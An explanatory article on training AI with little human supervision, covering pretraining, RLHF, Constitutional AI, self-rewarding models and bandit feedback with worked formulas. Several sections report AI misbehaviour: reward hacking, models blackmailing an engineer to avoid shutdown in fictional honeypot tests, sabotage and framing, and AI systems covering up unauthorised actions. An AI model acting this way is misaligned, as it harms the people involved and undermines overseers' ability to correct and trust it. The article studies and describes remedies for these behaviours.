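# Training AI with little human supervision: self-play, self-supervision and sparse feedback

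## What counts as human supervision, and why use less of it?

The developer of an AI assistant such as Claude or ChatGPT first trains a large neural network to predict text, using an enormous body of existing writing. This phase is called pretraining. In a second phase, post-training, the developer trains the network to answer questions and carry out tasks. For several years post-training relied heavily on people, who wrote example answers and picked the better of two answers from the model. Each such contribution is a label, which means a correct answer, demonstration, rating or comparison that a person supplies for training.

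Developers can now do much of this work with few new labels, and sometimes none. To see what they give up, it helps to know what the labels were for and where else in the process people make decisions.

### From raw text to release

Companies rarely publish enough about their training for an outsider to follow it. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) is an exception. It documents, stage by stage, how Amazon post-trained a model of that name, starting from a base model, the product of pretraining, that another developer had already made public. For the raw text and the decision to release, the example here is Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 instead.

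Pretraining needs no labels. The network assigns a probability to every possible next word of a passage, and the training program adjusts the network so that the actual next word becomes a little more probable. This is called self-supervised learning because the text supplies its own answers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists public web pages, private datasets and synthetic text from other models as sources of training text. The company cleaned this text by removing duplicates and running classifiers. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) puts the total at more than 10 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Nobody can read that much, so people choose the text by setting rules about data.

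*From Tokens To Agents* (2026) points out that a base model reproduces the patterns in its data, including misinformation and abuse. It also tends to continue a question instead of answering it. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on demonstrations, which are requests paired with good responses. Rufus-Air was trained on 9.01 million demonstrations from 17 public datasets. Chang and colleagues commissioned no new ones, and other language models had written many of the responses, so any human labels used to train those models affect Rufus-Air indirectly.

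The team did decide the mixture, whose proportions depend on whether one counts examples or text. General tool-use tasks make up 40% of the examples but only 14% of the text that the model learns to produce. For mathematics, the figures are 13% and 29%. The team also removed 4,187 examples that overlapped, or might overlap, with the tests it planned to run later. Some of this work required human judgment. A filter flagged 11,874 examples as possible leaks from one coding test, but the team kept them after seeing that they shared only routine scaffolding.

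After the demonstrations, reinforcement learning trains the model on its own attempts. Here the model is a policy, a rule that gives each possible output a probability. The policy produces an output and receives a reward, a number that measures how good the output was. Training then shifts probability toward outputs with higher rewards. Seven of Rufus-Air's eight stages follow this pattern.

In the stages for reasoning and programming, the reward comes from a verifier, a program or procedure that checks an output without a human, for instance by running code against a test suite. The programming stage raised Rufus-Air's score on LiveCodeBench, a set of coding problems, from 68.6% to 75.9%, and nobody had to rate an answer. People did choose the problems. They dropped those that the model could already solve and, in most stages, those that it never solved, because training has no better attempt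 to favour when every attempt at a problem earns the same reward. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, explains more generally that reinforcement learning can only work with what the model already tries, so a solution that never appears among its attempts can never earn a reward.

### Human feedback and how it goes wrong

Many qualities of an answer, such as tact or good prose, have no verifier. The usual remedy is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) breaks RLHF into three steps.

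1. People look at pairs of the model's outputs and say which they prefer.
2. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict those preferences. It gives each output x a score r(x), and a common choice is to read the difference between two scores as a probability: P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the prediction is that people pick A about 73% of the time. Training adjusts the scores until such predictions fit the recorded choices.
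3. Reinforcement learning trains the policy to raise the average of r(x), minus a penalty that grows as the policy drifts from the model it started as.

The second step saves human work because a reward model trained on some thousands of comparisons can score any number of outputs that no person will ever see. Human supervision also includes more than the comparisons, since somebody picks the raters and writes their instructions. Casper and colleagues note that OpenAI, in the work that led to ChatGPT, selected raters partly for agreement with its researchers' judgements. In practice the steps also repeat. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes production RLHF as a continuing process in which teams revise the preference data, the reward model and the safety policies.

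Rufus-Air's training ends with a stage called RLHF, although Amazon collected no new human comparisons for it. That stage raised the model's win rate on a creative-writing benchmark from 38.6% to 53.0%. GLM-4.5-Air, which the base model's own developer post-trained, scores 60.3%, and this is the only benchmark in the comparison where it beats Rufus-Air. A single benchmark is weak evidence, and the results don't tie the gap to human labels, but creative writing is a task where no program can check the answer. Anthropic still uses crowd workers for preference selection and adversarial testing, and it also trains toward a document called Claude's constitution, which describes the values Anthropic wants the model's behaviour to reflect.

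Training with a learned reward risks reward hacking, in which a model raises the measured reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. Casper and colleagues recount an early case in which researchers trained a simulated robot hand to grasp an object, using ratings from people who saw only flat images of the scene. The hand learned to move between the viewer and the object, which earned good ratings because it looked like grasping in the images.

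The problem still shapes training in 2026. Chang and colleagues ordered their training stages largely by how easily a model could game each reward. The verifiers for reasoning and code came early because they are the hardest to fool, though a program can pass a weak test suite without working. The preference reward came last because they considered the risk of gaming it real and wanted the policy to spend the least time under pressure to exploit it. The instruction-following stage also came early, even though a language model rather than a program graded the answers against a rubric, because the task was close to what the model already did and there was little to gain by fooling the judge.

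People then decide what to measure in the tests before release and what result is good enough. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 after finding that it stated answers confidently in a surprising number of cases where it was unsure, and that it made up facts slightly more often than its predecessor. People had to judge whether that was acceptable, because a score alone can't determine it. For questions of catastrophic risk, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the smaller Claude Sonnet 5 says that experts write up their findings and a Responsible Scaling Officer makes the final determination.

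### Three reasons to use fewer labels

Labels cost money. A learning system may need weeks of continuous play to master one Atari game. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) argued in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* that giving feedback on every action over that time is impractical, and this was a main reason for using a reward model. Casper and colleagues observe that long conversations take longer to judge, so a fixed budget pushes developers toward labeling short ones, and the model then gets worse guidance on long ones.

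Volume is a separate problem. Models now produce work faster than people can read it, and more money only partly solves this. The clearest evidence comes from software. GitHub, the site that hosts much of the world's code, handled about one billion changes in 2025 and 275 million a week by mid-2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) examined human review in about 2,100 public code repositories for AI work. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the amount of code from a typical regular contributor rose by 183%. Reviewers' comments per line fell to 36% of the earlier rate where the code showed signs of AI use, and to 46% where it did not. Comments are only a rough measure of attention, but the drop on apparently human code suggests that AI authorship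 is not the whole cause. It is consistent with reviewers having far more code to read in the same number of hours.

The remaining reason is that on some tasks people cannot tell good work from bad. Casper and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment in which people checked summaries written by a language model. Even with unlimited time, they missed more than half of the critical errors. That model was much weaker than today's, which do work that few people could check at all. Hiring better judges helps for a while. But Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI, pointed out in a talk, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), that at some point there is nobody left to pay who would give better labels.

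When people can judge the work but there is too much of it, or judging it all costs too much, developers can have people judge only a sample, train a reward model, or send people only the doubtful cases. They can test such a method by having careful people judge a few hundred outputs and measuring how often the method agrees. When people cannot judge the work, this test fails too, because there are no trusted answers to compare with. Adding more labels of the same kind makes matters worse if the policy learns from them what convinces raters. The judgement then has to come from somewhere else, perhaps from a verifier or from other models that help a person see what is wrong.

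The two situations overlap somewhat, because a reviewer with ten seconds per page is in much the same position as one who does not understand the page. Bodkin and colleagues expect AI to produce too much for humans to oversee long before it produces work that experts cannot understand, and they regard approval without comprehension as meaningless.

Scalable oversight means supervising AI on work that people cannot judge reliably, or cannot judge in the quantity needed. Bodkin and colleagues compare the separate origins of the two parts of this definition. In 2016, Dario Amodei and colleagues used the term for making effective use of limited human oversight in training. In 2022, Samuel Bowman and colleagues used it for supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. A method can make effective use of limited oversight without helping people supervise such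 systems.

Much of the field depends on the assumption, stated by Leike and colleagues in 2018, that for many tasks judging a result is easier than producing it. They gave an exception for outputs that are a bare yes or no, where checking the answer is as hard as working it out. Asking for an explanation usually makes checking easier again, because the judge can examine the reasoning.

### What a checker can settle

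Mathematics has the most complete verifier. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic, in practice by computer. On November 20, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers, as 17 million lines in the formal language Lean. A person reading one line a second without sleeping would need more than six months to finish it. The next day, after several independently written checkers had accepted the proof, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it without relying on anyone's opinion of the argument.

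Experts in number theory and in Lean had still done the essential work of vetting the formal statement, the few lines of code that define "the Riemann hypothesis" for the computer. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, shows how such lines can go wrong. It gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because zero is a natural number in Lean and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean reports no error in the statement. The post also examines 290 mathematical results that OpenAI published with Lean code, and finds about 38 in which the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that the code passed could easily assume so.

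At the other extreme are questions such as whether a company should close a factory to save the rest of the business, or which of two patients should get the only available organ. No program can check the answers by running them. A strategic choice has consequences, but they appear late and only for the option chosen. People may agree on every fact relevant to a moral question and still disagree about the answer. Leike and colleagues deliberately left open whose preferences a system should follow, and better reward models cannot settle that. AI research also involves questions of this kind. HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor* reported that by mid-2026 Claude could run a well-specified experiment at superhuman speed, but still had large gaps in what Anthropic calls research taste, the judgement of which problems are worth solving.

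### Few labels, many choices

Most of what people want from AI lies between these extremes, and the methods for training with little supervision use different substitutes for labels. All of them still require people to make choices, and a choice can matter far more than a label. Other raters can outvote someone who misjudges one comparison, but if a developer overlooks the case of zero when stating a theorem, every attempt to prove it is graded against the wrong target.

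In self-supervised learning, a model predicts hidden parts of unlabelled data, but people still choose the data. With bandit feedback, the model gets a score for the one answer it gave and isn't told what would have been better, so much depends on what the score rewards. Sparse feedback provides a few expensive judgements on a small share of the model's work, as in semi-supervised reinforcement learning, and someone has to choose that share. In self-play, a model trains against a copy of itself, or on tasks that a copy sets, under rules that people wrote. An intrinsic reward comes from the model's own confidence or its agreement with itself, so there is no outside judge, but people still decide when to stop training.

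## How far do unlabelled text and written principles get without human ratings?

A model learns most of what it knows in pretraining, and the kinds of post-training that need less human supervision depend on that knowledge.

### What predicting text teaches

A training program scores each prediction with a quantity called the loss. For a passage of T tokens, x₁ to x_T, the usual formula is

L = −(1/T) Σ log p(x_t | x₁, …, x_{t−1})

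Here p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, given all the tokens before it, and the sum runs over every position in the passage. A probability of 1 adds nothing to the loss, and lower probabilities add more.

In the sentence "Maya found a wallet and returned it to the owner, who thanked her warmly," a model might give "thanked" a probability of 0.5 after "who", then give "her" 0.8 and "warmly" 0.1. The loss for each word is the negative natural logarithm of its probability, so the three losses are 0.69, 0.22 and 2.30, an average of 1.07. Training then raises all three probabilities slightly.

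Now suppose Maya keeps the cash and the owner finds out. "Thanked" is now a bad prediction, although most of the words before it are the same. A model that tracked only which words tend to occur together would do badly on one version or the other. To do well on both, its internal state must differ between returning a wallet and keeping one, and that difference must affect its prediction of the owner's reaction. Human writing is full of thanks, complaints, reviews and verdicts, so a model that predicts it well must contain a lot of information about what people approve of, even though no one labelled which acts were good.

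*Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2023) reports results on a test of whether a model favours the more helpful, honest or harmless of two answers to a request. LLaMA-65B, a base model from Meta, chose correctly 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. ChatGPT, which was trained with human feedback, scored 87%.

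A model that represents approval does not necessarily act on it, though. The loss rewards predicting whoever is writing, so in a heist story the model should predict that the gang cheers when Maya keeps the cash. A base model learns both the gang's standards and the owner's, and uses whichever fit the context. It learns characters in the same way. According to Anthropic's *persona selection model*, an account of why AI assistants behave so much like people, developers do not mainly have to train human-like behaviour in. Post-training then has to make the model usually play one character, with one set of standards.

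### A thousand examples

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposed that models need very little post-training. Its Superficial Alignment Hypothesis holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that alignment only teaches it which style or format to use with people.

To test this, the researchers fine-tuned LLaMA-65B on 1,000 demonstrations, with no reinforcement learning. They took 750 from online forums and a how-to site, wrote 200 themselves, and drew the last 50 from an existing collection of tasks. Crowd workers then compared the model, LIMA, with assistants available in April 2023 on 300 requests. They rated LIMA's answer as good or better in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4 and 65% of comparisons with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF. LIMA also tended to beat a model the researchers had fine-tuned on 52,000 demonstrations.

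Those rivals are now obsolete, but LIMA's ablations (experiments that change one ingredient at a time) are still informative. On a smaller model, filtering forum answers for quality raised the average helpfulness grade by half a point on a six-point scale, while adding more examples of the same kind did little. LIMA used few new labels, but this filter relied on many existing human judgements. Each of the 400 answers from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, needed a score of at least 10, so users had already cast at least 4,000 more votes for these answers than against them.

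LIMA was weaker on safety. Its training set included 13 harmful requests with carefully written refusals. It responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test requests, but to only six of the ten with malicious intent, and it did worse when that intent was implicit.

Later work undercut the idea that alignment is only style. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) compared a model fine-tuned on LIMA's 1,000 examples with models fine-tuned on 1,000 examples of a single task, either school mathematics or multi-step reasoning questions. The task-specific models got far more answers right. But when GPT-4o judged the mathematics answers using LIMA's comparison method, it preferred the LIMA-trained model's answers, many of which were wrong.

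A thousand examples can hardly teach mathematics from nothing, so the result fits the view that pretraining supplied most of the ability. But it contradicts the claim that teaching a model a general style is enough to bring that ability out. It also casts doubt on LIMA's main results, because a judge who prefers well-presented wrong answers will overrate a model that has mainly learned presentation. Developers have not treated a thousand demonstrations as enough either. Amazon, for example, used nine million for Rufus-Air.

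### Replacing demonstrations with principles

Sun and colleagues wanted to do without most of the demonstrations too. Their method, Self-Align, needed fewer than 300 lines of human writing: 195 seed prompts, 16 principles and 5 worked examples. It also avoided the then-common shortcut of training on answers from an assistant that had itself learned from many human labels.

The base model first wrote many new requests patterned on the seed prompts. It then answered them with the principles and worked examples in its prompt. Each worked example included "internal thoughts" in which the assistant picks the principles that apply. For instance, when asked who is president in 2025, the assistant notes that its knowledge ends in 2021 and that the rules on candour and dated knowledge are relevant. The researchers next removed the principles, examples and thoughts, and fine-tuned the base model on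 the requests and answers alone. The resulting model answered as if the principles were still in its prompt. Its answers were too short, so the researchers finally trained it on longer ones it had written when instructed to elaborate.

The finished model, Dromedary, scored 83% on the two-answer test, up from the base model's 77%. Nearly all of the gain came from harmlessness, which rose from 71% to 91%, while helpfulness and honesty each rose by two points. The principles evidently changed which requests the model would refuse much more than how truthful it was. Dromedary still sometimes invented facts, against its rules, and the last stage had lowered its overall score by two points. Sun and colleagues relied on automatic tests and on GPT-4 as a judge, and left human evaluation to future work.

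The count of human labels also depends on which stages of training are included. *SALMON* (2023), the follow-up, used only six human demonstrations and added reinforcement learning guided by written principles. But the first phase of training its reward model used 160,000 human comparisons that Anthropic had published earlier.

### Constitutional AI

Anthropic had by then published the method that made written principles a standard part of training. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) set out to train a harmless assistant without any human labels for harm. They started with an assistant that had been trained with RLHF only to be helpful, so it would comply with dangerous requests. The constitution consisted of roughly ten principles and a few examples of how to apply them.

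1. Critique. The researchers give the assistant a request that crowd workers wrote to provoke a harmful answer. In one of their examples, a user wants to break into a neighbour's wifi and the assistant recommends an app for it. A fixed instruction then asks the assistant to identify what is harmful in its own reply, and it writes that the intrusion would violate the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal.
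2. Revision. Another instruction asks it to rewrite the reply without the harmful content. It now advises against the idea. The two steps can repeat several times, each with a principle drawn at random. The researchers then fine-tune a pretrained model on the requests and the final revisions.
3. AI comparison. The fine-tuned model writes two replies to each harmful request. A language model receives both as a multiple-choice question, together with a principle, and picks the reply that fits the principle better.
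4. Reinforcement learning. A reward model learns to predict those choices, along with human choices about helpfulness, and the policy trains against it.

The last two steps are ordinary RLHF, except that a model judges which answers are less harmful. Bai and colleagues first tested whether models could make such judgements, using 438 pairs of answers in which the better one was already known. Large models improved markedly when they reasoned in writing before choosing, and did nearly as well as reward models trained on several hundred thousand human comparisons.

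Crowd workers preferred the finished assistant to ones trained on human labels for harm. Part of the reason is that earlier raters had rewarded evasive answers, which trained the earlier assistants to give them. For the new evaluation, Anthropic told raters to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless replies. The result therefore partly reflects a change in Anthropic's view of what a good refusal looks like. Being able to act on such a change by rewriting a few sentences, instead of collecting tens of thousands of new labels, is part of the method's appeal.

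The same convenience makes a bad principle more harmful. A review of these methods, *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025), describes human feedback as noisy but largely unbiased, and AI feedback as consistent but biased. If three raters each err independently on a fifth of the comparisons, a majority vote errs on only about a tenth, but a model that misreads a principle will misread it in every comparison. The review also cites evidence that AI feedback sometimes made answers less correct, and that many reported gains may have come from using a much stronger model as the critic. In that case human labels still enter indirectly, as they did with Rufus-Air.

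Bai and colleagues called their choice of principles fairly ad hoc and thought a wider group should write them in future. Anthropic has since written a different kind of document. Axios' *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (January 2026) reports that it is meant to help Claude reason about values in situations nobody anticipated, whereas earlier training relied more on guardrails. According to Anthropic's announcement, *Claude's new constitution*, the document gives reasons for each value, is written mainly for Claude, and has final authority over any other training.

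### When the model ranks its own answers

Constitutional AI kept human comparisons for helpfulness. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, handed that judgement to the model as well. For each request, the model writes several candidate answers. The same model, following instructions for a judge, then scores them. The training program pairs answers that scored well with answers that scored badly, and updates the model by direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that learns from pairs without a separate reward model. For a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻, the loss is

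−log σ( β [ log(π(y⁺)/π_ref(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻)/π_ref(y⁻)) ] )

where π is the policy, π_ref is a frozen copy from the start of the round, β sets how strongly the copy holds the policy back, and σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the policy raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, compared with the frozen copy. The updated model then serves as both writer and judge in the next round.

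After three rounds, a 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 beat the June 2023 version of GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2.0, a leaderboard on which a language model picks the winners. The Llama model had also become better at judging answers. Yuan and colleagues hoped for a cycle in which better judging leads to better answers and the improved model then judges better still.

The same cycle can also reinforce mistakes. If the model has learned something false about a drug, it will tend to write the false claim and then, as judge, score it above a correct answer. Training makes the false answer more likely, so the next round gives the judge fewer correct answers to choose from. A human rater might share the mistake, but not automatically, as a judge made from the same network does.

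Biases of taste compound in a similar way. Model judges tend to favour long answers, so each round can lengthen them whether or not the extra text helps. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, also notes that if the judge stops improving while the answers keep changing, its feedback becomes less useful and reward hacking follows. A variant called Meta-Rewarding tries to fix this by having the model also grade its own judgements and train on those grades. It explicitly corrects for length, but the same network does the new grading, so the method offers little protection against errors that the writer and the judge share.

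This is visible in mathematics because answers can be checked. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) notes that earlier self-rewarding methods did poorly in mathematics, and has the model judge individual steps of a solution instead of whole answers. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026), a theoretical paper, replaces the judge with a reward based on confidence, the model's own log-probability for an answer.

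### Teaching the reasons

By 2026, Anthropic's models were producing much more for their own training than rankings and short revisions. The best account is *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026). It responds to a finding from the year before that, in a fictional scenario, models from several companies, including Claude, sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down.

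Nearly all of Claude 4's training in good behaviour had consisted of chat in which the model never used tools or acted on its own. The team's explanation for the misbehaviour is that, in unfamiliar situations, the model treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it the way such stories about AI usually go. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. This would be expected if the model had learned many characters in pretraining and post-training had reshaped only one of them.

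Their main measure was the model's average misbehaviour rate on a set of honeypots, scenarios that give it a goal and an unethical way to reach it. The honeypots tested for blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. The obvious remedy, training on responses that resisted temptation in thousands of similar scenarios written by Claude, worked surprisingly badly.

| Training data added to Claude Sonnet 4 | Size in tokens | Misbehaviour rate |
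| --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 22% |
| Good behaviour in similar scenarios | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with responses that reason about ethics | about 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of such responses | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

To get the third row's responses, the researchers gave Claude extra instructions, such as to be open about uncertainty and to leave final decisions to people, then deleted those instructions before training. Both sets of responses showed the model declining to misbehave, but the better set more often showed it explaining why.

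The advice set in the last row hardly resembles the test, since the user is the one tempted to break a rule or evade oversight, and Claude only gives advice. Yet training on it matched the test result of the largest honeypot set with about one twenty-eighth of the text, and did better on a broader automated audit of the model's behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the conversations using sections of the constitution, then rewrote each answer to fit the relevant section more closely. Without that final rewrite, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, nearly as high as with no extra training.

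The model that misbehaved in 22% of honeypot tests could also write the training material that nearly eliminated the misbehaviour, provided it could consult the constitution and revise its drafts. It must already have had a workable idea of good conduct that it did not reliably apply. In the honeypot experiments, filtering responses with the reward model that Anthropic was then using for RLHF gave worse results than filtering with a language model told what to look for. Nobody had to rate the conversations, but human judgement came in through the constitution, the instructions for generating data and the choice of tests.

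In a second group of experiments, the team went back to next-token prediction. They trained base models on synthetic documents about Claude's constitution, mixed with fictional stories in which an AI behaves well, and then gave them ordinary chat training. This cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. (The 65% is higher than the figure in the table because it covers only blackmail and comes from a different training process.) None of the stories targeted blackmail, and many were about everyday things such as setting boundaries or handling a difficult conversation. Documents also taught the content of the constitution better than chat transcripts with the same information. In runs on smaller models, the benefits lasted through later reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness.

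After document training, models gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what they themselves believe, which suggests they had not fully absorbed the lesson. The gap persisted in Claude Opus 4.5, a released model. Kutasov and colleagues also warn that their methods would not stop a model from learning to hack rewards if its training tasks reinforced that behavior.

### Does the training carry over?

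Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 directly on the synthetic honeypots, and its blackmail rate fell close to zero. But in situations far from that training, it still misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5, which learned by the broader methods. The low blackmail rate was misleading because the training was so close to the test that the test could no longer reliably detect the problem.

Kutasov and colleagues concluded that training that teaches principles can carry over to new situations. But seven months later their Anthropic colleague Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. By then Claude and other AI systems had aimed cyber exploits at real people and systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to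 take.

These assessments conflict less than they seem to. Both hold that narrow training tends to have narrow effects. In a few scenarios and an automated audit, the May experiments showed that the effects of some training data carry over much better than those of other data. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledged that the experiments cannot show how far the effects extend beyond those tests. Lindsey's view probably deserves more weight there, because deployment produces situations that nobody thought to test. Anthropic had also applied the broader methods to every production model from Opus 4.5 up to the May report, so the existence of those methods did not settle the question.

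Lindsey raises another difficulty for methods built on written critiques and explanations. Bai and colleagues had hoped that having models reason in writing would make their decisions easier to inspect, but Claude Mythos 5.2, a late-2026 model, is much better than its predecessors at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. In the May experiments, the reasoning that improved behaviour was the explanation given to the user, with the model's separate thinking mode turned off. Such an explanation can be good training material and still leave out some of the reasons for a model's actions.

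### Christiano's warning

Years before these experiments, Paul Christiano, who later led early work on learning from human preferences, argued against relying on what a model learns without supervision. Many AI researchers expected future systems to learn human concepts from raw data, so that people could state their goals in words. In *Unsupervised learning and AI control*, Christiano called this a reasonable hypothesis but a poor foundation for safety research. He wrote that researchers should assume a system can become good at tasks on which people can score it, and should avoid strong assumptions about its internal concepts.

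His example is a system that learns to recognise scenes containing humans. If people label the training images, a more capable system will get better at predicting their labels, mistakes included. Christiano saw no good reason to rely on an unsupervised system to learn which scenes really contain humans and be right where the labellers are wrong. He saw even less reason to do so for a concept such as "good", where it is harder to say what the right answer would be.

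He said explicitly that this was advice about research, not a forecast. He expected systems to learn the meaning of new words from very little data, and thought progress in unsupervised learning should make people somewhat more optimistic. He also predicted that even if unsupervised learning came to dominate, developers might still need supervised fine-tuning to get useful behaviour.

He was right on that last point. Self-Align and *Teaching Claude Why* both fine-tune models on selected answers, and Constitutional AI then uses reinforcement learning against a reward model. But the researchers he disagreed with were also right that a pretrained model can apply an instruction such as "identify what is harmful in this reply" sensibly to thousands of cases that no person has labelled. The results depend on the model having learned roughly what people mean by "harmful".

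None of these experiments tests the case that worried Christiano most. Crowd workers judged LIMA and Constitutional AI, and any reader can tell that blackmail is wrong. The model's concept agreed fairly well with human judgement in all these experiments, but only where people could make that judgement. A model that had learned what is harmful would pass the same tests as one that had learned what people would call harmful, though the two would differ on a plan whose damage no reviewer could foresee. Researchers have tried to elicit a model's knowledge of what is harmful directly, without labels, using methods such as Internal Coherence Maximization. They cannot use a written principle to distinguish the two models, because each would apply it in its own sense.

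## What can a model learn from one rating per answer?

A developer who doesn't want to leave all judgement to a model can ask people to give each answer a quick rating, such as a thumbs up or a number of stars, and train on the ratings. These cost almost nothing to collect because people give them while using the product.

One rating per answer is called bandit feedback, after the one-armed bandit, or slot machine. The rating covers only the answer the model gave, just as a player sees what one lever pays but not what the others would have paid. With a full label, such as a correct translation, a training program can check every word of the model's attempt and score any other attempt.

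In *Reinforcement Learning for Bandit Neural Machine Translation with Simulated Human Feedback*, Nguyen, Daumé and Boyd-Graber (2017) calculate that a model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has 50,000²⁰, or about 10⁹⁴, possible 20-token translations. The model gets a score for only one of them, and the score doesn't show where the mistakes are. Nearly all the other translations are gibberish, so this kind of training has to start from a model that already translates tolerably well.

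Much of today's reinforcement learning also gives the model one rating per answer. *RAPID* (2025) treats training on mathematics and coding problems as a contextual bandit, in which the prompt is the situation, the whole answer is a single action, and a checker returns one number. But a checker can score many attempts at the same problem, while a user normally sees only one.

### From a score to an update

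Training tries to raise the average reward for a prompt,

J = Σ π(y) r(y)

where π(y) is the probability the policy gives to output y, r(y) is the reward for it, and the sum runs over every possible output. Nobody can compute this sum, since almost none of the outputs will ever get a rating. But a program can estimate its gradient ∇J, the direction in which to adjust the network so that J rises fastest, from the outputs that people did rate.

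1. Only π depends on the network's parameters, so ∇J = Σ r(y) ∇π(y).
2. By the chain rule, ∇π(y) = π(y) ∇log π(y). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, calls this the log-derivative trick. It gives ∇J = Σ π(y) r(y) ∇log π(y).
3. This is now an average over outputs, weighted by how often the policy produces them. The program can therefore sample one output, get its rating, and use r(y) ∇log π(y) as an estimate of the gradient.

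The estimate is right on average, but any single estimate can be far off. Suppose a policy chooses between two answers with equal probability, and users give A five stars and B four. Let s be the parameter that controls the choice, with higher values favouring A. The slope of log π with respect to s is +0.5 for A and −0.5 for B. The update to s is therefore 5 × 0.5 = 2.5 when the policy chooses A and 4 × (−0.5) = −2 when it chooses B. The average is +0.25, which correctly favours A, but half of the updates push s toward the worse answer.

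The remedy is to subtract a baseline b, the expected reward, and use (r(y) − b) ∇log π(y). With b = 4.5, the update is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 when A comes up and (−0.5) × (−0.5) = 0.25 when B does, so both ratings make A, the better-rated answer, more likely. As long as b does not depend on the output sampled, subtracting it leaves the average update unchanged, because Σ π(y) b ∇log π(y) = b ∇Σ π(y), and this gradient is zero since probabilities always sum to 1. Nguyen and colleagues trained a second network to supply the baseline by predicting the rating from the source sentence and the words produced so far.

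A baseline does not show which part of an answer led to the rating. The log-probability of an answer is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, and *ARCA* (2026) points out that the usual methods multiply every term by the same number. If a twenty-word translation gets one star because of one mistranslated word, the update lowers the probability of the other nineteen words too. Their probabilities recover only over many ratings, as the same words appear in translations that people liked.

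### How much a rating carries

Information theory sets a limit on what a yes/no rating can teach. If a share p of ratings is positive, each one carries on average

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. That is 1 bit at even odds but only 0.47 bits when 90% are positive, since the next rating is then easy to guess. Mistakes reduce it further. At even odds, a rater who errs at random one time in five conveys about 0.28 bits about the right verdict. A reference translation carries much more. If a model gives each correct token a probability of one in four, which is 2 bits of surprise, a 20-token reference is worth 40 bits.

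Reinforcement learning becomes less efficient as tasks get longer. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* estimates that when a single attempt runs to more than a million tokens and ends in a pass or a fail, reinforcement learning yields on the order of a millionth as much information per unit of computation as pretraining.

*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) argues that the bits a model gets from rewards differ in kind from those it gets from pretraining. Most of what a model gets from pretraining concerns the next word of some text, which developers do not much care about, while a reward concerns success at the task itself. This is a good explanation of why so few bits can improve a capable model, but it assumes that the reward measures what the developer wants. A program that runs code against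 tests comes fairly close to doing so. A user's thumbs-down is more ambiguous, since it might mean that the answer was wrong or that it was unwelcome.

### Learning from old ratings

Companies usually have a log of ratings for an earlier model and want to know how a new one would have done. The average rating in the log describes the old model. Inverse propensity scoring corrects for this by weighting each rating by the new model's probability of giving that answer, divided by the old model's probability (its propensity) of giving it.

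estimate = (1/n) Σ rᵢ × π_new(yᵢ) / π_old(yᵢ)

Suppose the old policy showed answer A to 800 users, 480 of whom liked it, and answer B to 200 users, 160 of whom liked it, for an overall like rate of 64%. A new policy would show A 10% of the time and B 90% of the time. Each like for A then gets a weight of 0.1/0.8 = 0.125, and each like for B gets a weight of 0.9/0.2 = 4.5. The weighted likes add up to 480 × 0.125 + 160 × 4.5 = 780, and dividing by the 1,000 ratings gives an estimated like rate of 0.78 for the new policy. Calculating it directly from the like rates of the two answers gives the same result, 0.1 × 60% + 0.9 × 80% = 78%.

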